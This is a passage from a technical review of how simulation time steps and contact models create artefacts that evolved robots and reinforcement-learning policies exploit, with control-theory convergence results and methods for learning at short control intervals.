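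MuJoCo was by far the most consistent engine, including on a pile of falling capsules, where it was the slowest. RK4 was far more accurate than Euler for a chain of links that touched nothing, but it lost this advantage when there were contacts. This is expected because the order of an integrator describes its error on smooth motion. If a foot hits the floor during a step, the force jumps, and RK4's extra force samples within the step do not reliably find the moment of impact.

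In a second test, a robot hand gripped a capsule while the arm swung around. Erez and colleagues looked for the longest time step at which the hand still held the capsule at the end.

| Engine | Longest step that kept the grip |
|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 16 ms |
| PhysX | 2 ms |
| ODE | 0.25 ms |
| Bullet | 0.03 ms |

The values are accurate only to a factor of two, but the longest is about 500 times the shortest. Every engine held the capsule at a short enough step, so the grip works under all of their contact models. At longer steps, in the paper's words, the engines "effectively simulate a different physics model". A policy trained at such a step might learn to squeeze much too hard, or never learn to grip, even without exploiting simulation errors.

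The three researchers developed MuJoCo, as they acknowledge, and they chose tests that resemble the robots it was built for. They also compared each engine's results with its own results at a finer time step, which is the right way to measure discretisation error but doesn't show how closely the engine matches real contacts. The ranking may not hold for today's engines. At the time, for example, PhysX and Havok ignored some velocity-dependent forces on rotating bodies.

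Newer comparisons provide less information about the effect of the time step. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* warns that the penetration depths published for different engines are not comparable, and found only two engines whose own papers report one. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) collects results that show how much the contact engine or collision settings matter. In one manipulation test, the error in an object's position and orientation was 133.61 with the Bullet engine and 45.46 with Newton. In a navigation simulator, agents learned to slide along walls that would have stopped a real robot, exploiting a contact rule that is wrong at any step size. After researchers tuned the collision response, the correlation between simulated and real performance rose from 0.603 to 0.875.

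### Soft robots whose bodies set the time step

The best-documented case of a search exploiting late contacts comes from evolved soft robots. In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues built robots from small cubes, up to 1,000 in the standard setup. Some cubes were passive, and others swelled and shrank by 20% in a fixed rhythm. No controller reacted to the ground, so evolution could improve a robot only by changing its body. Each robot was scored on how far its centre of mass moved in ten cycles, and each run evolved a population of 30 robots for 1,000 generations.

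The experiments used the VoxCAD simulator. In *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Multimaterial 3D-Printed Objects*, Hiller and Lipson (2014) describe its floor as a spring as stiff as the cube that touches it. They accepted that cubes would sometimes sink significantly into the floor, because a stiffer floor would have required a shorter time step.

Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator in Cheney's work saved computing time by estimating the time step each robot needed from its number of cells, with fewer cells giving a longer step. Evolution shrank the bodies to only a few cells, which made the step so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator corrected the overlap with an upward force, the robot bounced, and the cycle repeated. The energy from these corrections made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the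 floor.

This case is unusual because the robot's design controlled the time step. Sims's swimmers could exploit only the errors that their simulator made at the step he had set. The soft robots could make the errors larger, since each cell they lost made the simulation coarser. Each candidate π had its own step h(π), so evolution compared scores from simulators of different quality. The candidates that gained most from inaccuracy were simulated with the least computation and the least accuracy. An engine that shortens its step when it estimates a large error has the opposite effect, because it simulates more violent movements more finely.

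The researchers made three changes:

- They increased the damping of contacts with the ground.
- They raised the minimum size of a robot.
- They adjusted the calculation of the time step to reduce ground penetration.

Only the last fix addresses the cause of the error. Extra damping only offsets the added energy, as it did for the oscillator. A minimum size stops evolution from choosing the longest time steps, but the time step still depends on the body.

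Hiller and Lipson's published rule sets the time step h from the stiffest and lightest connection in the body, not from the number of cells, so that hω stays below 1/(2π), or about 0.16. If the floor is about as stiff as that connection, the estimate kh²/m gives a surplus of at most about 2.5% per contact. The vibrating robots were presumably simulated with a much longer step than this rule allows, although the anecdote gives no step sizes.

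One of the gaits in the 2013 paper is a "jitter", in which the robot bounces the back of its body up and down to push itself forward. A soft body could plausibly move this way, but a video would look much the same if part of the energy came from errors in the simulated floor contact. Rerunning the same body with a shorter time step would show whether it did.

### Robots that learned to fly

Reinforcement learning has produced stranger movements, but the evidence about their cause is weaker. In *The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, a post on the forum for PyBullet (a Python interface to the Bullet engine), tingxfan reported training a simulated humanoid that eventually learned to fly. Another user tried to teach a quadruped to jump and found that it had learned to fly using its motors. A third wrote that a robot shot into the air whenever it began to fall over, but didn't say whether a learned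 policy was controlling it.

Erwin Coumans, who maintains the engine, replied that the cause could be joints hitting their limits, excessive forces or torques, too large a time step, or something else. He recommended lower torques and a smaller step. None of the users reported isolating the cause, so these cases are not established examples of exploiting the time step.

The effects of his suggestions are also hard to separate. A joint limit works much like a contact, because the joint overshoots the limit between two updates and the engine pushes it back. A stronger motor moves the joint faster and a longer time step lets it travel further between updates, so both increase the overshoot. Even if lower torques stopped the flying, the time step could still be part of the explanation.

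Surplus energy alone cannot keep a robot in the air. The forces inside a robot come in equal and opposite pairs, so a robot that touches nothing cannot push itself upwards. If it keeps flying, either the ground keeps pushing it or the engine fails to conserve momentum. Erez and colleagues found a possible source of such momentum errors when they simulated a humanoid floating without gravity. Engines that tracked the position of each body separately conserved the humanoid's momentum better than calculations based on joint angles, which PyBullet normally uses. It is unknown whether such an error could become large enough to overcome gravity.

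The first humanoid's reward is another complication because its training was "curiosity-driven", which usually means that the agent receives a bonus for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. Flying would earn that bonus even if it did not help with the task.

Some contact errors have little to do with the time step. When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some knocked the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air. In the video game NERO, evolved robots learned to walk up vertical walls by wiggling, which Lehman and colleagues trace to a little-known bug in the game engine. A robot that flies because of such a bug looks the same as one that flies because its time step is too long.

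## When a finer step removes the artefact and when it does not

Coumans's advice to use a smaller time step is the obvious remedy for a suspected discretisation artefact. This can mean running the trained policy in a finer simulator or training again in one, which usually produces a different policy. Running a fixed policy π in a finer simulator works if the simulation gap G(π) goes to zero as the step h shrinks. Retraining works if J_0(π_h), the true return of the policy that scores best at step h, approaches the best true return, J_0(π_0). Retraining can fail at every step size even when the gap goes to zero for every fixed policy.

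Sims's twitching swimmers suggest how an artefact can survive a finer step. At any fixed twitch frequency, the energy that explicit Euler adds per second goes to zero as the step h shrinks. But a new search run with a step four times shorter can find swimmers that twitch twice as fast, which restores the old rate of energy growth. The artefact then disappears only if something else, such as motor strength, limits the frequency.

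### A fixed policy in a finer simulator

Let e be the distance between the simulated state and the exact one. In each step, an integrator of order p adds a new error of at most C·hᵖ⁺¹, and the motion amplifies the existing distance by a factor of at most 1 + K·h:

e_next ≤ (1 + K·h)·e + C·hᵖ⁺¹

If both start from the same state, the distance after a simulated time t satisfies

e(t) ≤ C·hᵖ·(exp(K·t) − 1)/K

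Nešić, Teel and Kokotović adapt this standard bound from numerical analysis to systems under feedback control in *Sufficient conditions for stabilization of sampled-data nonlinear systems via discrete-time approximations*. If the reward changes smoothly with the state, the error in the return shrinks at the same rate, so the gap of a fixed policy goes to zero as the step gets finer.

The policy affects the bound through K. When the controller makes a decision at every physics step, K is roughly

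K = L_s + L_a·L_π

Here L_s and L_a measure how strongly the rate of change f responds to the state and to the action, and L_π is the steepness of the policy, meaning the largest change in action per unit change in state. Suppose L_s and L_a are both 1. Over one second, the factor (exp(K·t) − 1)/K is about 3.2 for a policy of steepness 1 and about 2,200 for a policy of steepness 9. With a first-order integrator, the steeper policy needs a step almost 700 times shorter for the same guarantee. With a fourth-order integrator, a step about five times shorter is enough, if C stays the same. (C often grows with steepness too.)

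These figures are for the worst case. A good balancing controller pulls neighbouring paths together, so its actual error can stay far below the bound even if the controller is steep. The bound is more informative for a policy that is steep where the motion is unstable, because a small integration error there can change the rest of the episode.

A policy that jumps from one action to another has no finite steepness, and the simulated path can then stay wrong at every step size. Nešić and colleagues give an example with two state variables:

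x₁' = x₁ + u₁
x₂' = u₂

The controller always sets u₁ = −2x₁. It sets u₂ = 0 when x₂ lies strictly between 0.1x₁ and 10x₁, and u₂ = −x₂ otherwise. From the starting point (1, 0.1), exactly on the boundary, explicit Euler keeps the state on the boundary as both variables shrink. The exact motion crosses the boundary in the first step, and x₂ then stops shrinking. After about 4.6 seconds, x₁ is close to 0.01 in both cases, but x₂ is about 0.001 in the simulator and about 0.1 in the exact system. A shorter step does not reduce this difference. Both systems eventually settle at zero, and few starting points lie exactly on a boundary, so an average return over random starts can converge even when some paths do not.

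The bound also applies only if the engine's error in a single step shrinks faster than the step size. It therefore does not cover Feldt's overflowing brake force or the false overlaps near thin basket walls.

### Hager's problem with a cost of zero

Retraining at a finer step would be safe if the gaps shrank uniformly over all policies, because the earlier decomposition bounds the real loss J_0(π_0) − J_0(π_h) by G(π_h) − G(π_0). The policy π_0 does not depend on h, so its gap goes to zero under the conditions above. But π_h changes with the step size, so a bound that holds for each policy separately does not guarantee that the gap of π_h shrinks.

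A small example comes from Hager (2000), in *Runge-Kutta methods in optimal control and the transformed adjoint system*. The task is to choose a control u over one second that minimises

½ ∫ (u² + 2x²) dt, with x' = ½x + u and x(0) = 1

Without control, x grows, and pushing it towards zero takes effort. Hager's formula for the best control gives a minimum cost of (e³ − 1)/(e³ + 2), or about 0.864.

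He then discretises the problem with the explicit midpoint rule, a second-order method that estimates the state halfway through each step and uses the rate of change there for the whole step:

x_mid = x_k + (h/2)·(½x_k + u_k)
x_next = x_k + h·(½x_mid + u_mid)

The optimiser may choose u_k and u_mid separately. The discrete cost adds up (h/2)·(u_mid² + 2x_mid²) over the steps, so it counts only the midpoints. Now choose

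u_k = −(4 + h)·x_k/(2h) and u_mid = 0

The first control changes the state by (h/2)·(½x_k + u_k) = −x_k, which makes x_mid zero. Since x_mid and u_mid are both zero, x_next equals x_k, so the state returns to 1 and the same controls can be repeated at the next step. Every term in the cost is zero, and no control can do better. This holds for every h.

The control is about −20.5 at h = 0.1 and −200.5 at h = 0.01. If a real actuator followed the same rule, applying u_k for half of each step and u_mid for the other half, the first push would bring x close to zero, at a true cost of about 10.5 for h = 0.1 and about 100 for h = 0.01. The true cost grows roughly as 1/h, even though the simulated cost is perfect at every step size.

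The midpoint rule gives the control u_k a weight of zero, so the cost omits the effort of applying it. *Symplectic Runge-Kutta schemes for adjoint equations, automatic differentiation, optimal control and more* (2015) describes the same problem in a related second-order scheme, where the controls at the zero-weight stage have no relation to the true optimum. Hager proves convergence when every weight is positive, as in RK4, the problem is smooth, and the cost rises sufficiently fast as the control departs from the optimum. The theorem guarantees that the discrete problem has a local minimum near the true one, but the discrete problem may have other minima elsewhere.

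Hager's repair is to use the same control at both stages. He credits it to a companion paper, *Second-Order Runge–Kutta Approximations in Control Constrained Optimal Control* (Dontchev, Hager and Veliov, 2000), which proves that the control error shrinks as h² for a special class of second-order schemes. Simulators for reinforcement learning usually hold the action constant over a physics step, so they already include this repair. An optimiser could still zero the midpoint state, but the objective would penalise the huge action required.

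Optimisation can also lower the order of accuracy. Hager solved one problem with two Runge–Kutta rules that are both third-order for ordinary simulation. Halving the step cut the error of one solution by the expected factor of eight, but cut the error of the other by only a factor of four. He also used both rules to plan a 193-day spacecraft transfer from Earth's orbit to that of Mars. With 2,000 steps, the estimated error in the distance from the Sun was at most 19 metres with the first rule and 14 kilometres with the second. RK4 keeps its fourth order in such problems, but the usual order of an integrator is not a reliable guide for every method.

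### A controller that settles only in the simulator

Hager's loophole depends on how the cost counts the controls. In a second example, from Nešić and colleagues, the simulator applies every action and the controller still fails. The system is a body that moves without friction along a line, with position x₁, velocity x₂ and acceleration u:

x₁' = x₂
x₂' = u

The controller measures the state once per control interval Δ and holds its action until the next measurement. Its designer uses explicit Euler with a physics step equal to Δ, and chooses

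u = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/Δ

In the Euler simulator, the state after one interval is

x₁_next = x₁ + Δ·x₂
x₂_next = −x₁ − x₂

The eigenvalues of this map, the factors by which its basic patterns of motion grow or shrink at each decision, are +√(1 − Δ) and −√(1 − Δ). Both have a size below 1 when Δ is less than 1, so the body settles at the target. The exact motion includes the distance ½Δ²u that the body covers while it accelerates, which explicit Euler leaves out:

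x₁_next = x₁ + Δ·x₂ + ½Δ²·u = (1 − Δ/2)·x₁
x₂_next = −x₁ − x₂

Its eigenvalues are 1 − Δ/2 and −1. Because of the −1, part of the motion reverses at every decision and never dies out.

With Δ = 0.1 s and a body initially at rest one metre from the target, the simulator's eigenvalues are ±0.949, and the distance shrinks to about 5 mm after ten seconds. The exact system's eigenvalues are 0.95 and −1. Its measured position also approaches zero, but its velocity ends up alternating between about +0.51 and −0.51 m/s, with the motor switching between about +10 and −10 m/s². Redesigning the controller for Δ = 0.01 s leaves the velocity alternating between about +0.5 and −0.5 m/s, but ten times as often and with ten times the motor acceleration.

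Keeping the controller designed for Δ = 0.1 s and shortening only the physics step does reveal the problem, as it should for a fixed policy:

| Euler steps per decision | Eigenvalue of the alternating motion | Share of that motion left after 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.949 | 0.5% |
| 2 | −0.974 | 7% |
| 10 | −0.995 | 60% |
| Exact motion | −1 | 100% |

Changing the integrator reveals the artefact even sooner. With semi-implicit Euler and one step per decision, the corresponding eigenvalue is about −1.05, so the oscillation grows almost 150-fold in ten seconds. But if the simulation step and the decision interval were shortened together and the controller redesigned each time, the simulated body would settle at every step size.

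In *A framework for stabilization of nonlinear sampled-data systems*, Nešić and Teel give a more extreme example, in which the action controls the rate of change of the acceleration. Their controller brings the Euler model exactly to rest in three steps. When the same controller is applied to the exact system, one pattern of motion grows by a factor of about 2.6 at every decision, however short the interval between decisions.

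These controllers and Hager's all use actions that grow at least as fast as 1/h as the step h shrinks. Explicit Euler's position error in one step is ½h²u. If u stays bounded, the errors from the 1/h steps in a second add up to a total proportional to h. If u grows as 1/h, the error in each step is proportional to h, and the total over a second may not shrink.

### Conditions that exclude such controllers

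Nešić and colleagues prove that a family of controllers, one for each h, also works in the exact system if it satisfies two kinds of condition. Let S_h(s) be the simulator's state one step after s, and X_h(s) the exact state, both under the controller designed for step h. The first condition is *one-step consistency*. On any bounded set of states,

|X_h(s) − S_h(s)| ≤ h·ρ(h), where ρ(h) goes to zero with h

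The second condition is that the simulated system settles at a rate that does not vanish as h shrinks. They express it with a Lyapunov function V_h, which works like an energy: it is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every simulated step. It must satisfy

V_h(S_h(s)) − V_h(s) ≤ −h·α(|s|)
|V_h(s) − V_h(z)| ≤ M·|s − z|

The function α is positive away from the target, and neither α nor M may depend on h. V_h must also lie between two fixed increasing functions of the distance |s|, so that a small V_h always means a state close to the target. Combining the conditions gives, for the exact system,

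V_h(X_h(s)) − V_h(s) ≤ −h·(α(|s|) − M·ρ(h))

In the exact system, V_h therefore falls wherever α(|s|) is larger than M·ρ(h). Very close to the target, α(|s|) is too small for this, so the exact state is guaranteed only to reach a small neighbourhood of the target and stay there. A smaller h makes the neighbourhood smaller.

A second theorem replaces the Lyapunov function with a direct bound on the simulated paths:

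|s_k| ≤ β(|s_0|, k·h)

Here the same function β applies for all small h, and it falls to zero as the elapsed time k·h grows. This requires the simulated path to stay close to the exact one over many steps. The error bound for fixed policies ensures this if its constants do not depend on h.

The sliding body settles fast enough in the Euler simulator, but it violates one-step consistency. The position mismatch is ½h²|u| = ½h·|x₁ + 2x₂|. Divided by h, this is ½|x₁ + 2x₂|, which does not shrink with h. For ordinary smooth systems under explicit Euler, one-step consistency holds if actions stay bounded as h shrinks, even if the policy is discontinuous. *Semiglobal exponential input-to-state stability of sampled-data systems* (Vallarella, Cardone and Haimovich, 2021) extends the approach to explicit Runge–Kutta methods. Its conditions also require bounded actions, but they guarantee convergence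 to the target itself.

Actions that grow as 1/h are a warning sign, but they do not prove that a controller will fail. Nešić and colleagues control the system x' = x + u with u = −(1/h + 1)·x. In the Euler model, the state reaches zero in one step. At h = 0.1, each step multiplies the exact state by about −0.05, so it also shrinks quickly. The one-step condition fails, but the Euler and exact paths stay close over many steps, so the second theorem applies.

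Bounded actions do not guarantee success either. Nešić and Teel describe a controller for the same system that uses only moderate actions but settles more slowly as h shrinks. At h = 0.1, the state shrinks by 0.5% per step in an approximate model but grows by about 0.02% per step in the exact system. The model's error per step is tiny, but it is at least as large as the progress per step. The condition on V_h excludes this controller because its progress per step is proportional to h², not to h.

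### Bounded actions and policies that react

Most simulated robots, like the Gym pendulum, have limited motors, so a policy cannot use actions of size 1/h. Suppose the motion is also smooth and deterministic, and the control interval is fixed. If the exact system and the simulator receive the same list of actions, one for each decision, the policy's steepness no longer matters, and because the actions are limited, one error bound covers all possible lists. If ε is the largest difference between the true and simulated returns of any list, then the list that scores best in the simulator has a true return at most 2ε below the best possible, and ε goes to zero with h.

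That guarantee applies to replay, in which the exact system receives the recorded actions whatever state it reaches. A policy reacts to the state, and a jump in the policy can turn a small error into a lasting one. Nešić and Teel's third example illustrates this with a body that moves by the commanded amount u once per second, in a simulator that moves it slightly too far, say by 1.01u. The controller chooses u so that the simulated body lands on the next lower whole number. From 2.5, the simulated body goes to 2, then 1, then 0. In the exact system, the first command takes the body to about 2.005. The next lower whole number is still 2, so the controller issues a tiny command, and the body creeps towards 2 without ever reaching it. Replaying the commands from the simulator would instead bring the body to about 0.025.

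Making the simulator more accurate does not free the body, which still lands just above 2. The problem affects more than a few starting points, because this controller steers the body to the boundaries where its action jumps. Neural network policies are usually continuous, but a steep one can change its action almost as abruptly. A successful replay of the simulated actions is therefore no evidence that the policy itself will work, and the policy can fail even if those actions were good.

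### Wrong gradients at collisions

Collisions can mislead training in another way, even when the simulated motion converges. Some simulators are *differentiable*, meaning they compute how a small change in a starting state or an action would change the result. Training can then follow this derivative, or gradient, towards a better score.

Consider a ball that moves towards a floor at 1 m/s without gravity and bounces off at the same speed. If it starts at height y and the simulation lasts one second, it ends at height 1 − y. A higher start therefore means a lower finish, and the gradient is −1. Now let a simulator reverse the velocity at the first update at which the ball is below the floor. If that happens after n steps, the final height is

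y + 1 − 2nh

A small change in y usually leaves n unchanged, so the computed gradient is +1. With h = 0.01 s, raising the start from 0.205 to 0.207 m raises the simulated finish from 0.785 to 0.787 m, but the true finish falls from 0.795 to 0.793 m.

The simulated final height, plotted against the starting height, is a sawtooth that climbs by h and then drops by 2h. A finer time step makes the teeth smaller, so the final height converges to the correct value, but the slope along each tooth remains +1. *DiffTaichi* (2019), which introduced a programming system for differentiable simulators, describes this effect and corrects it by calculating the *time of impact*, the moment within a step when the bodies touch. The correction hardly changes the forward simulation, and a robot controller optimised with it also worked in the simulator without it. The error here therefore affected the gradient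 used for training rather than the simulated motion.

Later work examines when the correction is sufficient. *Improving Gradient Computation for Differentiable Physics Simulation with Contacts* (2023) argues that adjusting the position after a collision is not enough if the direction of the contact force changes during optimisation. In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025), the gradient has the wrong sign at every step size when collisions are ideally elastic, but a shorter step reduces the error when contacts are spring-like. *Exact Collision Gradients for Ellipsoids in Differentiable Simulation* (2026) finds a remaining error in the usual estimate of the impact time, which assumes that the gap between two bodies closes at a constant rate. This error grows with the curvature of the bodies, the obliqueness of the collision and the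 time step.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms vary the actions at random and compare the returns instead of differentiating the simulator. If the variations move the ball by much more than the width of a tooth, the comparison measures the sawtooth's average slope, which is the correct −1.

### Convergence rates for randomised policies

Pham, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Discretization Error from Regularized Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time Stochastic Control*, prove how quickly the true performance of a re-optimised policy converges in one class of problems. Their policies are *regularised*: the objective includes a bonus of λ times the randomness of the action distribution, so the best policy is stochastic. They assume exact motion between decisions. The error comes only from holding each action for an interval Δ and counting the reward once per interval, not from the integrator.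 (They write h for this interval.)

Let N be the number of action dimensions, for example the number of motors. The policy that is optimal at interval Δ falls short of the best continuous-time controller by at most

C·λ·|ln λ| + C·λ⁻ᴺ·Δ·|ln Δ|

The first term comes from acting at random, and the second from the finite interval. Reducing λ lowers the first and raises the second. Setting λ = Δ^(1/(N+1)) balances them, and the bound then shrinks roughly as Δ^(1/(N+1)).

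For one motor, the bound scales with the square root of Δ. For a quadruped with twelve motors, it scales with the thirteenth root, so halving the bound requires an interval about 8,000 times shorter, even before counting the logarithmic factor. Pham and colleagues interpret this as the best achievable rate for regularised algorithms, but they prove only an upper bound, so actual policies may converge much faster. They also report that an earlier method, which uses the structure of the continuous-time equations, achieves an error proportional to Δ.

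The assumptions exclude most of the simulators discussed so far. The motion and the reward must be bounded and smooth, which rules out hard contacts. The proof also needs random noise that the policy cannot influence to act on every state variable, including positions, because this noise smooths out differences between nearby paths. For a system without noise, Pham and colleagues construct a policy that switches direction every half Δ of distance. With decisions at intervals of Δ, the state moves steadily away from its starting point, while under continuous control it never gets more than Δ/4 away. Although the motion is unstable in this example, the returns barely differ.

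The theorem also requires future rewards to lose value quickly. The minimum discount rate includes a term equal to twice the largest sensitivity of the motion to the state. That sensitivity is 15 for the Gym pendulum, so even with suitable noise added, the discount rate would have to be at least 31 per second. A reward one step (0.05 s) later would then count for only about a fifth as much, but swinging the rod up requires planning over many steps.

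## How the interval between decisions changes learning

A policy retrained on the Gym pendulum at a finer step may score worse because it can no longer exploit simulation errors. But the control interval in that task shrinks along with the physics step, so the policy may also have failed to learn because it had to decide too often. We can isolate the effect of frequent decisions by assuming that the simulator solves the equations of motion exactly and only the control interval Δ changes.

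### Why the best action becomes hard to identify

Many algorithms choose actions using two functions. V(s) is the return from following the policy from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s for one interval and then following the policy. If Q(s, a) is higher than V(s), action a is better than the policy's choice.

Let r(s, a) be the reward per second, and let a reward t seconds away count with weight exp(−βt), where β is the discount rate. Then

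Q(s, a) = Δ·r(s, a) + exp(−βΔ)·V(s_next)

In a short interval the state moves by about Δ·f(s, a), so V changes by about Δ·∇V(s)·f(s, a), where ∇V is the slope of V with respect to the state. The discount exp(−βΔ) is about 1 − βΔ. Multiplying out and keeping the terms up to size Δ gives

Q(s, a) = V(s) + Δ·q(s, a) + smaller terms
q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ∇V(s)·f(s, a) − β·V(s)

Among the leading terms, only q depends on the action, and Δ multiplies it. As Δ shrinks, Q therefore approaches V for every action.

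In the Gym pendulum, switching from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other changes the angular acceleration by 12. If V rises by 1 for each unit of angular velocity, the Q-values of the two torques differ by about 0.6 at Δ = 0.05 s and by about 0.012 at Δ = 0.001 s. A neural network that estimates Q with errors of about 0.1 will usually rank the torques correctly at the longer interval, but will do little better than guess at the shorter one. A single wrong choice has almost no effect at the short interval, but a network tends to make similar errors in neighbouring states, so it can keep choosing the wrong torque for a whole swing.

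Rescaling the rewards does not help, because it changes V and the differences between actions by the same factor. Deterministic policies have the same problem. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for training them, estimates Q with one network and uses the slope of Q with respect to the action to move the policy toward actions with higher Q. That slope is Δ times the slope of q, so when Δ is small, it is also too small to distinguish from the estimation error.

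The derivation assumes that V changes smoothly. Tallec and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in the pendulum task at the boundary between states from which the motor can lift the rod directly and states from which it must swing the rod first. A brief push across that boundary greatly changes the return, so the actions there remain easy to tell apart.

### Learning the rate instead of the value

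The function q is the return gained per second of departing from the policy, and it does not shrink as Δ shrinks. In 1994, Leemon Baird proposed learning it directly. His method, advantage updating, estimates V and the ratio (Q − V)/Δ separately. He tested it only on a problem with linear motion and a quadratic cost.

Tallec and colleagues turned it into deep advantage updating (DAU), which uses neural networks. Splitting Q into two parts creates an ambiguity: adding a constant c to V and subtracting c/Δ from q leaves Q unchanged, so at small Δ a slight error in V can hide a huge one in q. They remove the ambiguity by training a network g and defining

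q(s, a) = g(s, a) − g(s, π(s))

This makes q exactly zero for the policy's own action, as it should be.

The researchers compared DAU with DDPG at several intervals, with five runs each. DAU performed well across the intervals on the pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot called Ant. At short intervals, DDPG got worse on Ant and on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane, and became more erratic on the pendulum. DAU's results also varied with the interval on Half-Cheetah. The researchers suggest this is because the robot can settle into moving on its head or back, which makes V change abruptly between neighbouring states. The cart-pole results were too noisy to interpret.

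Random disturbances make q harder to learn. Over an interval Δ, they change the state's value by an amount proportional to √Δ, while the action's effect on it is proportional to Δ. If both constants of proportionality are 1, the noise is 10 times as large as the action's effect at Δ = 0.01 s and 100 times as large at Δ = 0.0001 s. At such short intervals, an algorithm that minimises the squared error of one-step predictions mostly fits the noise.

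Jia and Zhou's continuous-time q-function (2023) extends the rate to such systems by adding a term for the curvature of V. Nguyen (2026) explains in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* that Jia and Zhou avoid the squared one-step error by requiring that the discounted value plus the accumulated difference between reward and q has no predictable drift. This condition is sound, but it requires optimising V and q together, which is hard. On all four simulated robots in Nguyen's experiments, their method scored lower than soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns Q and a stochastic policy.

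### Random actions that cancel out

Short intervals also make good behaviour harder to discover. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2021) gives the example of a point that moves left or right at speed 1 for two seconds. It earns a reward only if it ends at least 1 unit from where it started. An untrained policy picks the direction at random at each of N decisions.

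Each decision moves the point by 2/N. The variances of independent moves add, so the variance of the final position is N·(2/N)² = 4/N, and its standard deviation is 2/√N. With 100 decisions, the standard deviation is 0.2, so the reward is five standard deviations away.

| Decisions in two seconds | Control interval Δ | Standard deviation of the final position | Chance of a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
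| 4 | 0.5 s | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| 20 | 0.1 s | 0.45 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.02 s | 0.2 | about 1 in 1.8 million |

The task is equally easy in all three rows for a policy that keeps moving in one direction, but a learner that never encounters the reward cannot learn from it. The quadrupeds described earlier use the 0.02 s interval.

A common way to explore is to follow the policy most of the time and take a random action with a small probability ε. Tallec and colleagues prove that, as Δ shrinks, the resulting motion approaches the one produced by a fixed blend:

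s' = (1 − ε)·f(s, π(s)) + ε·(average of f over the random actions)

In the limit the controller no longer explores at all. It just follows a slightly different deterministic motion.

One remedy is noise that persists over time. The usual choice is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which adds to the action a disturbance z that changes at each decision according to

z_next = z − κ·Δ·z + σ·√Δ·ξ

where ξ is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution. The disturbance keeps roughly the same direction for about 1/κ seconds, whatever the control interval. If the point in the example held each random direction for half a second, it would find the reward as often with 100 decisions as with four.

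The same independence harms *policy-gradient* methods, which make actions more likely if high returns followed them. Their simplest estimate multiplies the return of an episode by the sum of the random parts of all its actions, so more decisions mean more random terms. Park and colleagues prove that the variance of this estimate is at least

T·c / (Δ·σ²)

Here T is the length of the episode, σ is the smallest standard deviation of the action noise, and c is a lower bound on the variance the return would still have if the action noise were fixed. Halving Δ therefore doubles the bound. The proof requires some randomness outside the policy. In the paper's measurements on eight MuJoCo tasks, the variance also grew at short intervals with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which already includes several techniques for reducing variance.

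Another remedy is to repeat actions. The policy can output an action and a duration, which makes its behaviour independent of how finely the simulator divides time. However, the policy can't respond to a push that arrives before the duration ends. Park and colleagues' method, safe action repetition (SAR), outputs an action and a radius instead. The controller holds the action until the state is farther than the radius from its value when the action began, so a strong push ends the repetition at once.

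The experiments tested SAR at intervals from 0.5 ms to 50 ms, with eight runs per setting. Ordinary PPO deteriorated at short intervals, while PPO with SAR mostly kept its performance and was often best at the shortest interval. It also beat DAU on most tasks, and at the shortest intervals it made about 18 times fewer decisions on average. When the robots were pushed at random, SAR did better than chosen durations on most tasks. SAR needs a sensible measure of the distance between two states, which is hard to define if the observations are camera images.

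### Discounts, rewards and update sizes

Many settings of a learning algorithm count decisions and not seconds. A common choice is to discount rewards by a factor of 0.99 per decision, which reduces the weight of a reward to about 37% after 100 decisions. That takes five seconds at Δ = 50 ms but only 0.1 s at 1 ms. With the shorter horizon, a pendulum policy has no reason to swing the rod backwards first. To keep the task the same at every interval, Tallec and colleagues use

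discount per decision = exp(−βΔ)
reward per decision = Δ·r(s, a)
learning rate = α·Δ

In DAU, the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to the time step Δ, because a simulated second contains 1/Δ updates and the size of each update before multiplication by the learning rate does not depend on Δ. If the learning rate shrinks more slowly than Δ as Δ approaches zero, the network's parameters can grow without limit in an arbitrarily short simulated time. If it shrinks faster, they stay at their initial values.

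These rules do not fix an algorithm that learns Q directly. When Tallec and colleagues applied all three to DDPG, it did slightly worse than with the discount rule alone.

Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, tested such rules on a simulated reaching arm. They fixed the physics step at 2 ms and varied only the control interval, from 4 ms to 64 ms. With standard settings, PPO learned well at 16 ms but failed at 4 ms. PPO updates its policy after a fixed number of decisions, and 2,000 decisions cover 32 seconds of experience at 16 ms but only 8 seconds at 4 ms. Making the number of decisions per update inversely proportional to the control interval improved the results. On a real robot arm, PPO with standard settings did much worse at 10 ms than at 40 ms, and the same correction raised its performance at 10 ms to the 40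 ms level or slightly above.

The discount rule did less well. It preserves whatever horizon it starts with, so it helps only if that horizon suits the task. On the simulated arm, applying it at short intervals made both PPO and SAC worse. For SAC, a search over discount factors showed that the starting horizon was too long. The best factor at 16 ms was about 0.851 (a horizon of 0.1 s), while the standard factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 1.6 s. Leaving the factor at 0.99 while shortening the interval to 4 ms cut the horizon to 0.4 s, which happened to be closer to the best value. On a double pendulum, where the best factor was 0.9987 (a horizon of about 12 s), the standard factor impaired learning at short intervals. On the real arm, tuning the factor at 40 ms and then rescaling it let SAC learn almost as well at 120 ms.

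A smaller mismatch remains even with the right discount rate. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a reward usually arrives at the end of an interval, together with the next state, but algorithms discount it as though it had arrived at the beginning. If the first two intervals last Δ₁ and Δ₂ and bring rewards r₁ and r₂ per second, the usual return begins

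Δ₁·r₁ + exp(−βΔ₁)·Δ₂·r₂ + …

Their correction discounts each reward by one more interval:

exp(−βΔ₁)·Δ₁·r₁ + exp(−β(Δ₁ + Δ₂))·Δ₂·r₂ + …

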